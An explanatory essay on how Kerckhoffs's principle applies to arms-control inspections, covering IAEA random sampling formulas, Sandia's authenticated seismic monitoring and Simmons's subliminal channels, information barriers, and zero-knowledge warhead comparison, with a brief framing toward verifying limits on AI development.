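# Kerckhoffs's principle and secret inspection methods in arms control and AI verification

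## What does Kerckhoffs's principle say, and what would count as the key in an inspection?

Kerckhoffs's principle is that a cipher, and by extension any other security system, should be designed to stay secure even when the opponent knows everything about it except a key. A key is a short secret that its owner can easily change if it is exposed, like the combination of a safe. The principle dates from an 1883 article, and most civilian cryptography now follows it.

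Arms inspectors follow Kerckhoffs's principle only in part. The designer of a cipher machine assumes that the enemy has one and has taken it apart. But an inspector who swabs a wall in a nuclear plant may be hoping that the plant's owners don't know how faint a trace of uranium the swab can reveal, since owners who knew would clean harder or move the work elsewhere. The same inspector may then pick ten containers at random and measure them, which works just as well if the owners have read the whole procedure. Anyone who wants states to verify limits on each other's AI development faces the same choice between methods that depend on secrecy and methods that don't.

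### From Kerckhoffs to Shannon

In the early 1880s, hardly anyone in the French army below a commander-in-chief used a cipher, but some generals wanted one for every regiment and outpost. Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist who taught German in Paris, set out what such a cipher would need in *La cryptographie militaire* (1883). He began by noting that a few people who exchange letters for a short while can manage with almost any ingenious scheme. The chiefs of an army, however, share one system for an unlimited time, cannot change their conventions whenever they like, and should carry nothing that would help the enemy read a captured dispatch.

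Kerckhoffs listed six requirements. Four of them ask that the cipher be unbreakable in practice, work by telegraph, need only one person to carry and operate it, and be easy to use under strain. The two that matter for inspections are these:

- The system must not demand secrecy, and it must be able to fall into enemy hands without harm.
- The correspondents must be able to pass on and remember the key without written notes, and to change it at will.

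People who cite Kerckhoffs's principle usually mean the rule that a system must remain secure even if it falls into enemy hands. In *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*, their preface to a reissued English translation, Gantmann and Akhawe remark that readers often forget the clause requiring that the key can be changed. For inspections, that clause is the more useful of the two.

Kerckhoffs used "secrecy" to mean the secrecy of a system's material part, such as its tables, codebooks and devices, and not of the key. If many officers hold a secret codebook, the army may lose it at every engagement one of them fights in, even if no clerk commits treason. Armies had lost ciphers before. During Napoleon's war in Spain, for example, a Spaniard stole the cipher of the French commander Suchet and used it to help retake Mequinenza and Lérida. Kerckhoffs condemned the army's code dictionary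 solely because it depended on this kind of secrecy. For the same reason, he judged a device he admired unsuitable for war, a perforated plate that the Austrian colonel Fleissner had refined until its messages seemed indecipherable.

Some officers thought these requirements too strict. They argued that battlefield orders lose their value within three or four hours, so a cipher only needs to resist attack for that long, and that the army can always change the key. Kerckhoffs answered that a besieged commander's report to the relieving force stays sensitive for much longer, and that anyone who breaks one message can immediately read every other message in the same key. He added that an army must be able to change keys but should not count on doing so amid the mishaps of a long campaign.

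Claude Shannon, an American mathematician at Bell Laboratories, gave the idea its mathematical form in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949). He defined a secrecy system as a family of reversible transformations that turn messages into cryptograms. Each transformation has a probability, and the key is the label that picks one of them. Shannon assumed that "the enemy knows the system being used", meaning that the enemy knows every transformation and its probability and lacks only the key. The other keys the sender might have used protect the message. A family with only one transformation therefore gives no secrecy, because the codebreaker can simply reverse it.

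Shannon assumed that the enemy knows the system being used. He called this assumption "pessimistic and hence safe", but realistic in the long run, since designers must expect the enemy to find out their system eventually. He compared it to the theory of games, in which each player assumes that the opponent discovers the strategy. Real codebreakers may often not know which type of cipher they face. Shannon's answer was that the analyst can treat the choice of type as part of the key and give each type a probability.

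A system with many possible keys can still be weak. A cipher that swaps each letter of the alphabet for another has about 4 × 10²⁶ possible keys, but Shannon estimated that about 30 letters of intercepted English are enough to leave only one plausible reading. Similarly, an inspector who randomly chooses which of a thousand containers to open can still fail if the measurement cannot tell a full container from an empty one.

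### What the principle leaves open

Under Kerckhoffs's principle, designers assume that the opponent has the design, but they may still keep it secret. Diffie (2015) recalls that Shannon's theory grew out of a 1945 report that was classified confidential. Kerckhoffs himself wanted more than the principle requires. In his article he urged the war ministry to give up secret methods altogether and accept only a system that military schools could teach openly and neighbouring countries could copy, partly because officers who had learned to break ciphers would make fewer blunders with their own. Whether open study produces stronger designs is a separate and largely empirical question.

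The principle also allows secrets other than the key. Citizendium's *Kerckhoffs' Principle* quotes Steven Bellovin, a computer security researcher, who blames much of the quarrel over "security through obscurity" on people who misunderstand this. His example is Enigma, the German cipher machine of the Second World War. British codebreakers lost time because they did not know how the keyboard connected to the rotors, even though this wiring was fixed and not part of the key. Bellovin still advises against relying on such secrets.

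A key is better to rely on than a design, partly because it is easier to replace. An army can replace a key by sending a few digits to its units, but to replace a machine it has to invent, test, build and distribute a new one while the old one is still in use. Losing a key also exposes only the messages sent under it, whereas losing a design exposes everything if security rested on that design. CERIAS's *Security Through Obscurity*, from a computer security centre at Purdue University, borrows the word "brittle" for a mechanism that relies on a secret design, because once someone discovers the algorithm, little or no protection remains and the mechanism can't be repaired. Petitcolas (2023), in *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, concludes that any security system should have few secrets and make them easy to replace.

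For inspections, the largest advantage of a secret key may be that its owner can calculate how much protection it gives. The owner knows how many possible keys there are and chose one at random. Nobody can calculate the chance that an opponent has already learned a secret design, because that depends on spies, defectors, careless talk and work in the opponent's own laboratories.

### Hosts, inspectors and the odds of getting caught

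In an inspection, the host is the state that owns the site and may be cheating, and the inspector is the state or international body that checks on it. The process normally begins with a declaration, in which the host reports what it has and what it does. The best-developed example is the safeguards system of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. A state with a comprehensive safeguards agreement must first list all the nuclear material the agreement covers, within 30 days of the end of the month in which the agreement takes effect, and then report later changes.

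The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) defines safeguards as the technical means the agency uses to verify states' commitments. They include accounting, seals, cameras and on-site inspection, in which inspectors enter the host's facilities to examine records and make their own measurements. The risk of early detection is meant to deter states from breaking their commitments, but the IAEA concedes that it cannot give absolute assurance.

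States also watch one another from outside with satellites, sensors and signals collection, known in arms control as national technical means. Governments found these easier to accept than inspectors on their territory. *The politics of verification*, a 1985 study from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), reports that 20 of 22 American verification proposals included intrusive checks such as on-site inspection, compared with 6 of 9 Soviet ones. By then the Soviet Union had accepted reconnaissance satellites as legitimate. It still had reasons to be wary of monitoring in general. SIPRI notes that the techniques are the same as those of military intelligence, and that data proving compliance can also help to aim a missile.

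The detection probability is the chance that a given set of checks finds a given violation. The IAEA splits it into the chance that inspectors select an item the host has tampered with and the chance that their measurement then identifies the tampering. Soundness is stricter. A check is sound if a false claim has only a small, stated probability of passing it, whatever the host does. This must hold even if the host has studied the check for years, so a soundness figure cannot rely on the host being ignorant of anything except the key.

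Suppose a store holds 100 containers with 2 kilograms of plutonium in each, and the inspector wants to detect a loss of 8 kilograms. A host that empties whole containers has to empty four. The IAEA's basic formula for the number of items to check is n = N × (1 − β^(1/D)), where N is the number of items, D is the smallest number the host must tamper with, and β is the accepted chance of missing all of them. With N = 100, D = 4 and β = 0.1, the inspector must check 44 containers. For an even chance of detection, 16 are enough. Even if the host knows the formula, the instrument and the number 44, it still has about a nine in ten chance of getting caught.

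The formula assumes that measurement error is negligible, and a well-informed host will exploit that assumption. The host could instead take 80 grams from every container. Any container the inspector picks is then short, but only by 4%, so detection depends on whether the instrument can measure a shortfall that small. A sound check has to cover this strategy too, so the IAEA divides its samples among methods suited to gross, partial and very small defects.

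### Four things an inspector can keep secret

An inspector who wants to surprise the host has four different kinds of secret available:

1. The random choice: which item, place or time the inspector will check.
2. The method: that a technique exists, or how it works, as with the analysis of dust on a swab.
3. The threshold: how sensitive a known method is, or how large a discrepancy must be before it raises an alarm.
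4. Prior knowledge: what the inspector has already learned from satellites, informants, other governments or earlier visits.

Kerckhoffs's test is to ask of each one what the inspector would do the morning after the host found out.

If the random choice leaks, the inspector can draw again. For example, if the host learns on Monday that the team will open container 17 on Tuesday, the inspector loses that one check and can replace it with a new draw. The rules for drawing can be entirely public, because knowing them does not help the host predict the date of a visit. *A Scheme for Randomized Inspections*, by Lu and Teichmann at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States, describes a general scheme for meeting set targets for detection probability with less inspection effort. The scheme works partly because the host cannot predict the visits. Lu's *A Model for Randomized Unannounced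 Inspections at Any Time* extends the approach to visits that may begin at any moment.

In some ways this secret is easier to keep than the one Kerckhoffs had in mind. An army must get its key to correspondents scattered over a war zone and protect it for as long as the messages matter. An inspector need not share the draw with anyone outside the team, and it can stop being secret once the team reaches the container. But the host must commit to a declaration before it learns which containers were chosen, or it can change the declaration to fit. Advance notice also reveals the date of a visit, though not the choice of containers. Under the standard agreements, the IAEA announces a routine inspection at least 24 hours ahead where plutonium or uranium enriched above 5% is involved, and at least a week ahead elsewhere, although it may make some visits with no notice. A host that could predict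 or steer the draw would defeat every inspection until the inspector changed the method of drawing.

The method is much harder to replace. An inspector whose secret technique becomes known needs another way to find the same violation, and none may be physically possible. Meanwhile, the host can adapt at all its sites at once. Shannon's treatment of unknown ciphers suggests a way around this. An inspector with several adequate techniques can tell the host about all of them and decide at random which to use on a given day. The technique then becomes part of the random choice and is as easy to replace as any other draw. An inspector with only one technique has nothing to choose between, like Shannon's system with one key.

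Inspectors can change an alarm threshold, but lowering it to catch more thefts also causes more false alarms. Nuclear plants never balance their books exactly, because every measurement has some error, so inspectors must decide how large a gap to treat as suspicious. The IAEA gives two or three standard deviations as typical limits. At three, an honest plant sets off the alarm about 0.3% of the time, and a host that removes one standard deviation's worth of material has about a 2% chance of setting it off. At two, the chance of detecting that removal rises to 16%, but the false alarm rate at honest plants rises to nearly 5%. The standard deviation itself depends on the quality of the measurements, so the IAEA can't simply decide to reduce it. The host can also learn about it from experience, because the IAEA sends each state formal statements of the discrepancies it found and the amounts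 of material unaccounted for.

The inspector's prior knowledge is a different kind of secret. A host that does not know what the inspector has seen cannot safely write a false declaration, because it may leave out a building that another state has photographed. The IAEA accepts such information, including what states collect by their national means, and keeps its detailed approach to each state in internal documents. But the inspector cannot replace one fact with another once the host finds out that the inspector knows it, and asking about the building tells the host that someone saw it. The photograph is still evidence, but the inspector loses the surprise and perhaps the source, if the host can work out where the satellite was or who talked.

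Only the random choice, then, behaves like a key. Most real inspections combine it with other secrets, which makes their strength easy to misjudge. An inspector can calculate the detection probability that remains when the host knows the method, the threshold and everything in the inspector's files, and can state that figure openly. The other secrets may raise the probability, but nobody can reliably estimate by how much, because that depends on what the host has found out, which the host has no reason to reveal.

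## Why does the host usually know everything about equipment placed on its territory?

Equipment is harder to keep secret than a random draw, which an inspector can keep private until it matters. The host has to agree before an inspector can leave a sensor on its territory for months or bring a detector near one of its warheads, and it can refuse any device it doesn't understand. Hosts have used this power to ask for designs, software and custody of the device itself. Because the host will usually learn how the equipment works, inspectors have little choice but to adopt Kerckhoffs's assumption that the opponent has the system.

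### Why hosts ask for the designs

A monitoring device is a sealed box from a foreign laboratory, with sensors, a power supply and often a transmitter. A spy agency would build something very similar to bug a nuclear plant. SIPRI reports that in the early Cold War, the Soviet Union regarded attempts to verify military activities without disarmament as equivalent to espionage.

*Protecting Nuclear Safeguards Monitoring Data from Tampering* (Johnston, Timmons and Warner, 2007) explains that the adversary in treaty monitoring is the host, which owns the building. The host will often insist on fully understanding the monitoring strategy, the hardware and the security techniques, for reasons that range from safety and counterintelligence to reciprocity and nationalism. In ordinary security work, by contrast, "adversaries are not ordinarily briefed".

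The briefing may include the source code, and the inspectors will probably have to disclose the encryption algorithm too. Johnston and colleagues doubt that refusing would help much, since by Shannon's reasoning an adversary can usually work out the algorithm anyway. A host state can also use its own mathematicians and computers to analyze whatever it learns.

Unlike an eavesdropper, the host also knows what the instrument should have recorded, because the events took place in its own building. This is enough to defeat even the one-time pad, the only cipher that mathematicians have proved unbreakable. The pad is a list of random digits as long as the message. The sender adds each pad digit to the matching message digit and drops any tens. If a radiation monitor reads 1663 and the pad digits are 3907, the monitor stores 4560, and an eavesdropper who sees 4560 learns nothing about the reading.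 But the host knows that the reading was 1663, so it can subtract that from 4560, digit by digit, to recover 3907. If it can get into the recorder, it can replace 4560 with 3907, which the inspector will decrypt as 0000, meaning no radiation.

Johnston and colleagues didn't want to rely on seals to protect the recorder from the host, because their team had defeated every seal it studied. They proposed that the recorder encode each digit with a fresh random substitution table and erase the table immediately after use. A host that breaks in afterwards can infer only one entry of each erased table from the true reading. To falsify five past digits, it would have to guess five other entries, with odds of about one in 59,000. The inspectors can show the host the whole program, and only the tables and a starting number stay secret.

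### A message the host can read but not forge

Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, had worked on a closely related problem since about 1970. If a treaty banned all nuclear tests, each side would want seismic stations on the other's territory to detect explosions. Ross Anderson's *Nuclear Command and Control*, a chapter of a textbook on security engineering, describes how the builders put the seismometers in a steel tube, lower it into a drill hole and fill the hole with concrete. Anyone who tries to dig the tube out will probably shake the seismometers enough to be detected.

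The data still has to leave the country over lines that the host controls. The inspector fears that the host will explode a bomb and send a recording of quiet ground. The host fears that the station will collect other information and send it home with the seismic data. Encrypting everything so that only the inspector could read it would satisfy the inspector but worry the host even more. Sending everything unencrypted would reassure the host but leave the inspector more worried about forgery. *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) describes Sandia's way of satisfying both, called message authentication without secrecy, which lets the host read every message but not forge one.

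A receiver can recognise a genuine message only if it contains something the receiver expects and a forger cannot supply. In *The Practice of Authentication*, Simmons (1986) gives an American military procedure as an example. Sender and receiver hold matching sealed packets, each containing the same short random sequence. The sender opens a packet, adds the sequence to the end of the message and encrypts the result. The receiver decrypts it, opens the matching packet and checks the ending. If the sequence carries r bits of information, an enemy who cannot break the encryption has a 2⁻ʳ chance of guessing a string that passes. The encryption also ties the ending to the message, so an enemy cannot cut it off and attach it to a false one.

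Suppose the station used a cipher of this kind, in which the same key encrypts and decrypts. Without the key, the host cannot tell what is leaving its territory. If the host has the key, it can read the message, but it can also encrypt a false recording with the right ending, and the inspector will accept it. One compromise is to use a new key for every message and give the host each key as soon as the message has been sent. The host cannot then use the old key to forge messages, but it learns what a message contained only after it is too late to stop it. Simmons thought the host might find this risk unacceptable for a very long message.

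In two-key ciphers, which cryptographers invented in the 1970s, one key encrypts, another decrypts, and nobody can feasibly work out the encryption key from the decryption key. The station holds the encryption key inside the sealed package, while the host and the inspector both hold the decryption key. The host decrypts each message before forwarding it and checks that it contains only the expected data. The inspector also decrypts the message and knows that only the station could have produced it.

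In Simmons's example, each message consists of 48 bits of data followed by 16 zeros, and this format is not secret. Of the 2⁶⁴ possible 64-bit strings, only 2⁴⁸ end in 16 zeros. A good cipher scatters the encrypted forms of these acceptable messages among all 2⁶⁴ strings, in a pattern that the host cannot find however many genuine messages it has seen. If the host makes up a string, the chance that it decrypts to an acceptable message is 2⁴⁸/2⁶⁴ = 2⁻¹⁶, or one in 65,536.

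That is the chance for a single blind guess, but a host with the decryption key can decrypt made-up strings in private until one ends in 16 zeros. This takes about 65,536 attempts on average, which is trivial for a computer. The other 48 bits would be arbitrary data rather than the recording of quiet ground the host wanted, so the forgery would probably look wrong. A longer ending removes the problem, because a search for 100 zeros would take about 10³⁰ attempts.

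The only secret left is the encryption key, and even its origin can cause a dispute. A state that dislikes what a signed message reveals might claim that the official who generated the key had defected and forged the message. Anderson explains that the package therefore had to generate its own key after both sides had sealed it, so that no official on either side ever knew the key. Simmons's later paper, *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy*, describes chaining two or more private authentication channels so that each party needs to trust only the part it contributed. No data is ever secret from any participant, and an undetectable forgery would require all the parties to collude. By 1996 a Sandia paper, *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty*, was recommending public-key authentication for the treaty's international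 network, with data authenticated at all critical stations.

### The subliminal channel

The host in this scheme reads every message and finds exactly what it expects. Simmons discovered that the station could still send information without the host detecting it.

His simplest example hides one bit. The cipher secretly has two encryption keys, e₁ and e₂, and one decryption key that undoes both, so every seismic reading has two encrypted forms. The station uses e₁ to send a hidden 0 and e₂ to send a hidden 1. The host decrypts whichever form it receives, gets the correct reading followed by 16 zeros, and forwards the encrypted message. The inspector also decrypts it, then encrypts the reading under both keys to see which form arrived, and so learns the hidden bit. With more keys, the station could hide more bits.

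Simmons called this a subliminal channel. In this version, each hidden bit reduces authentication by one bit. With two encrypted forms for every reading, there are 2⁴⁹ acceptable strings instead of 2⁴⁸, so a blind forgery passes with probability 2⁻¹⁵, twice as often as before. The host cannot notice the difference, because under reasonable conditions detecting the channel is as hard as breaking the cipher. Simmons first presented the idea in 1983 as a puzzle about two prisoners who exchange messages monitored by a warden. According to *On the limits of steganography*, the puzzle was a ruse to interest academics in verifying nuclear arms treaties, then a classified subject.

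Digital signatures turned out to have much more room for hidden messages. In the scheme that Taher ElGamal had just proposed, the signer has a permanent secret number u and picks a new random number r for every signature. The signature on a message m consists of two numbers. One is x = wʳ mod p, where w and the prime p are public. The other is y, which the signer chooses so that m = ux + ry (mod p − 1). Anyone can check the signature without knowing u or r, but someone who knows u can solve the equation for r. The station can therefore use a secret message as r, and an inspector who has u can read it. The signature still passes every test the host can apply, and the hidden message can be as long as the open one.

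The host has to trust that the secret number r is arbitrary. The signature protects the inspector against forgery only if outsiders don't know r, but a number that looks arbitrary to the host may be an encrypted message, which makes r the best place to hide a spy's report.

Even a few hidden bits can reveal an important secret. Anderson retells Simmons's account of a Carter administration plan to move 100 missiles at random among 1,000 silos, so that a Soviet first strike would have to destroy every silo. A Soviet sensor in each silo would send one signed bit indicating whether the silo held a missile, and the Americans would relay these bits without revealing which silo each came from. Ten bits are enough to number 1,024 silos, so if each sensor had hidden ten bits in its message, Moscow could have learned which silos held missiles. Some signature schemes make this possible even if nobody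 shares the signing key. The sensor tries one random number after another until ten agreed bits of the signature match the silo's number, which takes about a thousand attempts.

The United States never used this shell game, and some of the history is uncertain. *Revisited the mystery of the faulty disarmament protocol* (2018), a blog post about Simmons's recollections, reports one reader's doubt that the SALT II treaty required any cut in the Minuteman missiles in the story. Simmons may have been thinking of the MX missile instead, but the arithmetic is the same for either.

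One remedy, which Anderson recommends, is a completely deterministic signature scheme such as RSA. A given message and key always produce the same signature, so the device has nothing to vary. *Subliminal-Free Authentication and Signature* (Desmedt, 1988) instead keeps the randomness but takes control of it away from the station. In this design, the host becomes an "active warden" that alters the traffic as well as reading it. The station convinces the inspector that a message is genuine by answering random questions, and every question and answer passes through the host. The host multiplies the station's numbers by its own random numbers so that the proof still works but any pattern the station put into them is lost.

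The inspector's questions could also carry hidden instructions to the station. To prevent this, the host mixes its own random bits into the questions. Before seeing the inspector's bits, the host sends the inspector an encrypted copy of its own, which it cannot change later, so neither side can steer the result. Desmedt considered the problem solved, with exceptions he listed. The station can still send one bit by breaking the protocol so that the host halts it, though the host will notice. The public key may also contain a little hidden information, and excluding it takes extra work. A device can also signal through the timing or modulation of its transmissions, which no change to the mathematics prevents.

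### Certification against authentication

A seismic station records something that the host has agreed to reveal, but a measurement to confirm that an object is a nuclear warhead contains secrets. A warhead's gamma rays depend on the exact composition of its plutonium, which the host may regard as sensitive. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also forbids nuclear powers from helping other states make nuclear weapons.

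The usual answer is an information barrier. The UK Government's *UK arms control verification programme* describes its simplest form as a device that takes data from a detector, compares them with agreed criteria and gives only a pass or a fail. The United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on such devices from 1996 to 2002 under the Trilateral Initiative. They had reviewed every available way of measuring plutonium and concluded that any of them could reveal weapon secrets to an inspector who saw the raw data. Their device was to check that plutonium was present, that it contained at most one part plutonium-240 to ten parts plutonium-239, and that its mass was above an agreed minimum.

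Both sides have to examine a device like this, and they look for different faults. In *Designing Protocols for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, Philippe, Barak and Glaser use the standard terms for these checks, certification and authentication. Certification assures the host that the equipment cannot reveal classified information and is safe to use in the building. Authentication assures the inspector that the equipment works as designed and displays genuine measurements. A device that always shows a green light, whatever it measures, would easily pass certification but be useless to the inspector. If a device gave perfect results but also kept a copy of the spectrum, a dishonest inspector could use it to obtain classified information.

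The two examinations conflict. Each side wants to be the last to handle the device before it is used, because whoever has it last could alter it. The conflict is worse after the measurement, because the device has processed secret data and the host will not let the inspector take it away. The inspector therefore cannot do the most useful test, which is to dismantle the unit that gave the result.

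Philippe and colleagues report that people who work on these projects usually conclude that the host will in practice supply the barrier. This makes certification fairly simple but authentication extremely difficult. The inspector has to search for hidden switches in hardware and software that the host built, and may have to do so on the host's premises with the host's tools. A hidden switch could be as simple as one that turns the light green whenever an operator holds down a certain button, and it could behave perfectly in every test. Publishing the design helps the inspector in this case, since the host already knows it.

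In 2007, the United Kingdom and Norway began designing a barrier together to try to avoid the problem of a single supplier. Because Norway has no nuclear weapons, the partners could not use information that might help someone build one, so neither had anything to hide from the other about how the device worked. Norway and the United Kingdom describe the result in *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) as a light, battery-powered unit made of standard commercial electronics, which tests only whether the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 is above an agreed threshold. The UK Government (2010) reported a first field test of two prototypes in June 2009, during a mock inspection in Norway. In autumn 2012, the partners measured real plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland, with inspectors from Euratom, the European nuclear agency, present. They then changed the analysis to make it more accurate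 and tested it in 2014 on internationally recognised standard samples.

Joint design lets both parties know what the device is supposed to be, but the inspector still can't be sure that the actual unit matches the drawings or that the host hasn't rigged the surroundings. Norway and the United Kingdom met the second problem in a 2010 exercise at a British nuclear weapons site. The British, who played the host, would not discuss how they built the containers for warhead parts and withheld the building plans. The Norwegian inspectors could not judge how well their seals or radiation detector would work, and they worried that the host might "spoof" the measurement. The host may therefore know everything about the inspector's equipment while the inspector knows little about the place where it will run. Norway and the United Kingdom concluded that both parties must look after the equipment's security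 at every stage, from deployment to retrieval.

Philippe and colleagues suspect that inspector-supplied equipment has more promise than most people assume, because the host can examine a foreign device however it likes. In one of their designs, the inspector brings a single-use information barrier that gives only a pass or fail. The host takes custody of it in front of the inspector, runs the measurement, reads the result and commits to it in a form it cannot change later. The device then belongs to the host, which may test it, repeat the measurement or cut it to pieces. The host releases the result once it is satisfied that the device worked as claimed.

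In this design, the host keeps the secret data, and the inspector, who built the box, knows what is inside it. However, a dishonest inspector could program the box to answer a different question from the agreed one, or to send a message through a sequence of passes and fails, one bit per measurement. The host would have to find this when it takes the box apart. A host that sees a fail could also falsely claim to have found a hidden function and refuse to release the result, so the inspector would need a way to tell a real complaint from an excuse.

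Random selection among identical units gives both sides some protection, whoever builds them. The Trilateral Initiative considered having the IAEA build the equipment and the states review it, but a review might have taken 18 months. The negotiators preferred to have the states build several copies, and the IAEA take one away to examine and seal the others. Johnston and colleagues describe the same idea with the roles reversed, for the memory sticks that carry the inspectors' secret tables into a recorder. The inspectors lay out three or five sticks. The host picks one at random for the inspectors to install and keeps another to take apart and check for hidden code.

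How much this helps depends mostly on how many units the suspicious party examines. Suppose the supplier rigs some units and the other party always recognises a rigged one when it examines it. With three units, one installed and one examined, a supplier who rigs one or two has a one in three chance of getting a rigged unit installed without being caught. With five units and still only one examined, a supplier who rigs two or three succeeds 30% of the time. If the other party examines all four remaining units, the chance falls to 20%, and with 20 units and 19 examined it falls to 5%. The supplier can know all of this in advance. Only the other party's pick has to stay secret, like a cryptographic key, until the supplier has handed over the units.

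These odds hold only if an examiner can recognise a rigged unit, and nobody can promise that for a modern microchip. Philippe and colleagues think that certifying and authenticating the same barrier may be "an elusive goal". They have worked mostly on zero-knowledge checks, in which the equipment never records the secret.

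## Can an inspection work when only the random choice is secret?

In at least two kinds of inspection, the inspector keeps only a random choice secret from the host, which comes close to what Kerckhoffs asked of a cipher. Nuclear inspectors have used random sampling in this way for decades. Physicists have designed a way to compare nuclear warheads without measuring anything secret about them, though so far they have tried it only on stand-ins in the laboratory.

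### Drawing containers from a list

The IAEA's sampling formula follows from a short argument. If an inspector picks n of N containers at random, any given container escapes with probability 1 − n/N. If the host has falsified d containers, all of them escape with a probability of roughly (1 − n/N)^d. Setting this equal to β, the accepted chance of a miss, and solving for n gives the formula that called for 44 checks in a store of 100 containers:

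n = N(1 − β^(1/d))

Suppose a host must falsify ten (d) of 1,000 stored containers (N) to get the amount it wants, and the inspector accepts a 5% chance (β) of missing all ten. The tenth root of 0.05 is about 0.741, so the inspector needs to check 1,000 × (1 − 0.741), or 259 containers. That is slightly too many, because inspectors don't put containers back after checking them, so each clean one drawn makes the next draw a little more likely to hit a falsified one. The IAEA's *Safeguards Technical Manual* (1982) gives a closer formula, n = ½(1 − β^(1/d))(2N − d + 1), which yields 258. According to *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, the agency's simpler formula, which gave 259 here, never overshoots by more than three items in any case that matters for safeguards.

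A host that doesn't know which 259 containers the inspector will open can still choose how many to falsify, and falsifying fewer lowers its risk of being caught. The inspector has a 99.8% chance of catching a host that falsifies 20 containers, a 78% chance if it falsifies five, and a 26% chance if it falsifies one. The 95% figure therefore depends on the claim that the host must falsify at least ten containers to get what it wants.

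The formula also assumes that every container holds the same amount. Jaech and Donoho (1989), in *Sample Sizes for Attributes Inspection When Strata are Heterogeneous*, point out that this is generally not quite true. A well-informed host would empty the fullest containers first. If the eight fullest hold as much as ten average ones, the host's chance of escaping detection rises from 5% to 9%, and the inspector has to base the sample size on eight emptied containers instead of ten.

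The host could also spread the theft over different kinds of material. The IAEA manual gives the example of a fuel plant with seven groups of items. The two largest are 12,000 feed items of 20 kilograms of uranium each and 47,760 items of 5 kilograms each. The inspector checks 470 of the first and 475 of the second, enough in each case to have a 95% chance of detecting the loss of 1,500 kilograms from that group alone. If the host takes 600 kilograms from each of these groups and the remaining 300 from three others, it has a 30% chance of escaping notice in each of the two large groups. But it has to escape notice in all five, and the chance of that is 4.4%. Two other ways of dividing the theft give 4.9% and 4.3%.

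These figures stay below 5% for a simple reason. A host that takes a share s of the total from one group escapes there with probability β^s. To escape everywhere it needs the product of these terms, and since the shares add up to one, the product is β. (Rounding the samples up to whole items makes the real figures slightly lower.)

The manual also treats the inspection as a game, in which the host picks the falsifications most likely to escape detection and the inspector picks the sample sizes that minimize that chance. This gives samples of 479 and 477 items for the two large groups, compared with the earlier 470 and 475. Planning for a host that knows the sample sizes and plays its best strategy therefore adds only 11 items across the two groups.

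### Comparing warheads without measuring them

An inspector who picks a container of plutonium at random can usually measure its contents, but measuring a warhead would reveal its design unless an information barrier hid it. Glaser, Barak and Goldston object in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* that once the parties have set the barrier's thresholds, the host knows exactly which frauds will go undetected. For example, if the test requires a minimum mass of plutonium, the host can present that mass and keep the rest. A comparison with a real warhead is harder to pass with a fake, because the fake has to match the real one in every respect that the radiation measurement can detect.

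The comparison borrows from zero-knowledge proofs, which cryptographers invented in the 1980s to convince someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Physics World's *Nuclear-inspection protocol inspired by game of marbles* explains the idea with marbles. Alice has two cups and wants to prove to Bob that they hold the same number of marbles, N, without revealing N. She prepares two buckets with 100 − N marbles in each. Bob decides which cup she empties into which bucket, then counts the marbles in each bucket. If she is honest, he finds 100 in both, a number he knew beforehand. If the cups hold 30 and 40, she can prepare buckets of 70 and 60 and hope Bob chooses the right pairing, but half the time he will find 90 and 110.

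Glaser, Barak and Goldston (2014), in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification*, replaced the marbles with neutrons. Philippe, Barak and Glaser restate the method for a host that wants to show that object B is identical to object A:

1. The host takes two pieces of film, exposes each in advance with the negative of A's radiograph, and seals them in envelopes.
2. The inspector decides at random which envelope goes behind A and which behind B.
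3. The host and inspector expose both objects to radiation, which adds each object's image to the negative already on the film. Each side monitors the strength of the beam with its own instrument.
4. They open the envelopes. If both films are a flat grey, the objects match their negatives. If part of an image remains on either film, they don't.

In practice the film would be an array of gel-filled tubes in which tiny droplets turn into visible bubbles when neutrons strike them. These detectors contain no electronics to rig. Suppose the two sides agree on a total of 1,000 bubbles per tube, and the host knows that a real warhead will let through enough neutrons to make 400 at a certain position. The host gives that tube 600 bubbles in advance. The inspector counts about 1,000, which is what the tube would have shown with nothing in front of it. The count varies a little by chance, but the advance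 bubbles vary in the same way, so the variation reveals nothing about the warhead.

The host knows almost everything about this procedure in advance. In Glaser, Barak and Goldston's *Toward a Secure Inspection System for Nuclear Warhead Verification Without Information Barrier*, the inspector announces the angles and detector positions before the host prepares the detectors. The host also knows the warhead's design and every detail of the measurement, and may rehearse in the real facility. Only the pairing of detectors with objects is kept from the host until it has handed the detectors over.

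### The odds for a host that cheats

Suppose B is a fake. If the host supplies two negatives of A, the fake will leave an image whichever envelope it gets. The host does better by supplying one negative of A and one of B. The inspector then picks one of the two possible pairings at random. Both films come out grey if each object is in front of its own negative, and both show an image if the objects are swapped, so the host passes with probability 1/2.

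If the inspector repeats the test with new films and a new random choice each time, the host has to be lucky in every round, so its chance of passing all n rounds is 2⁻ⁿ. That is about 3% for five rounds and 0.1% for ten.

A cheating host has a 50% chance of passing one round. Philippe, Barak and Glaser describe one successful round as leaving a 50% probability that the objects are identical, which is not quite right because the probability that the host is cheating also depends on what the inspector believed beforehand. An inspector who thought there was a 10% chance that B was fake should lower it to about 5% after one success.

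Testing many objects together is more efficient than repeating the test on one pair. Suppose the host presents 25 warheads that it says are identical to A and prepares 26 negatives, which the inspector distributes at random among A and the 25 warheads. If one warhead is a fake, the host's best plan is to include one negative made for it. The fake receives that negative with probability 1/26, so the inspector catches the host with probability 25/26, or about 96%.

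The host has the same 1/26 chance of passing if all 25 warheads are copies of the same fake and only the reference, A, is real. It prepares 25 negatives of the fake and one of A. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2016) shows that the host has its best chance when it fakes either one object or all but the reference, and assumes that it will fake all but the reference. A state might accept a 96% risk of exposure to hide 25 warheads but not to hide one. A second round with new negatives reduces the host's chance of passing to 1/676.

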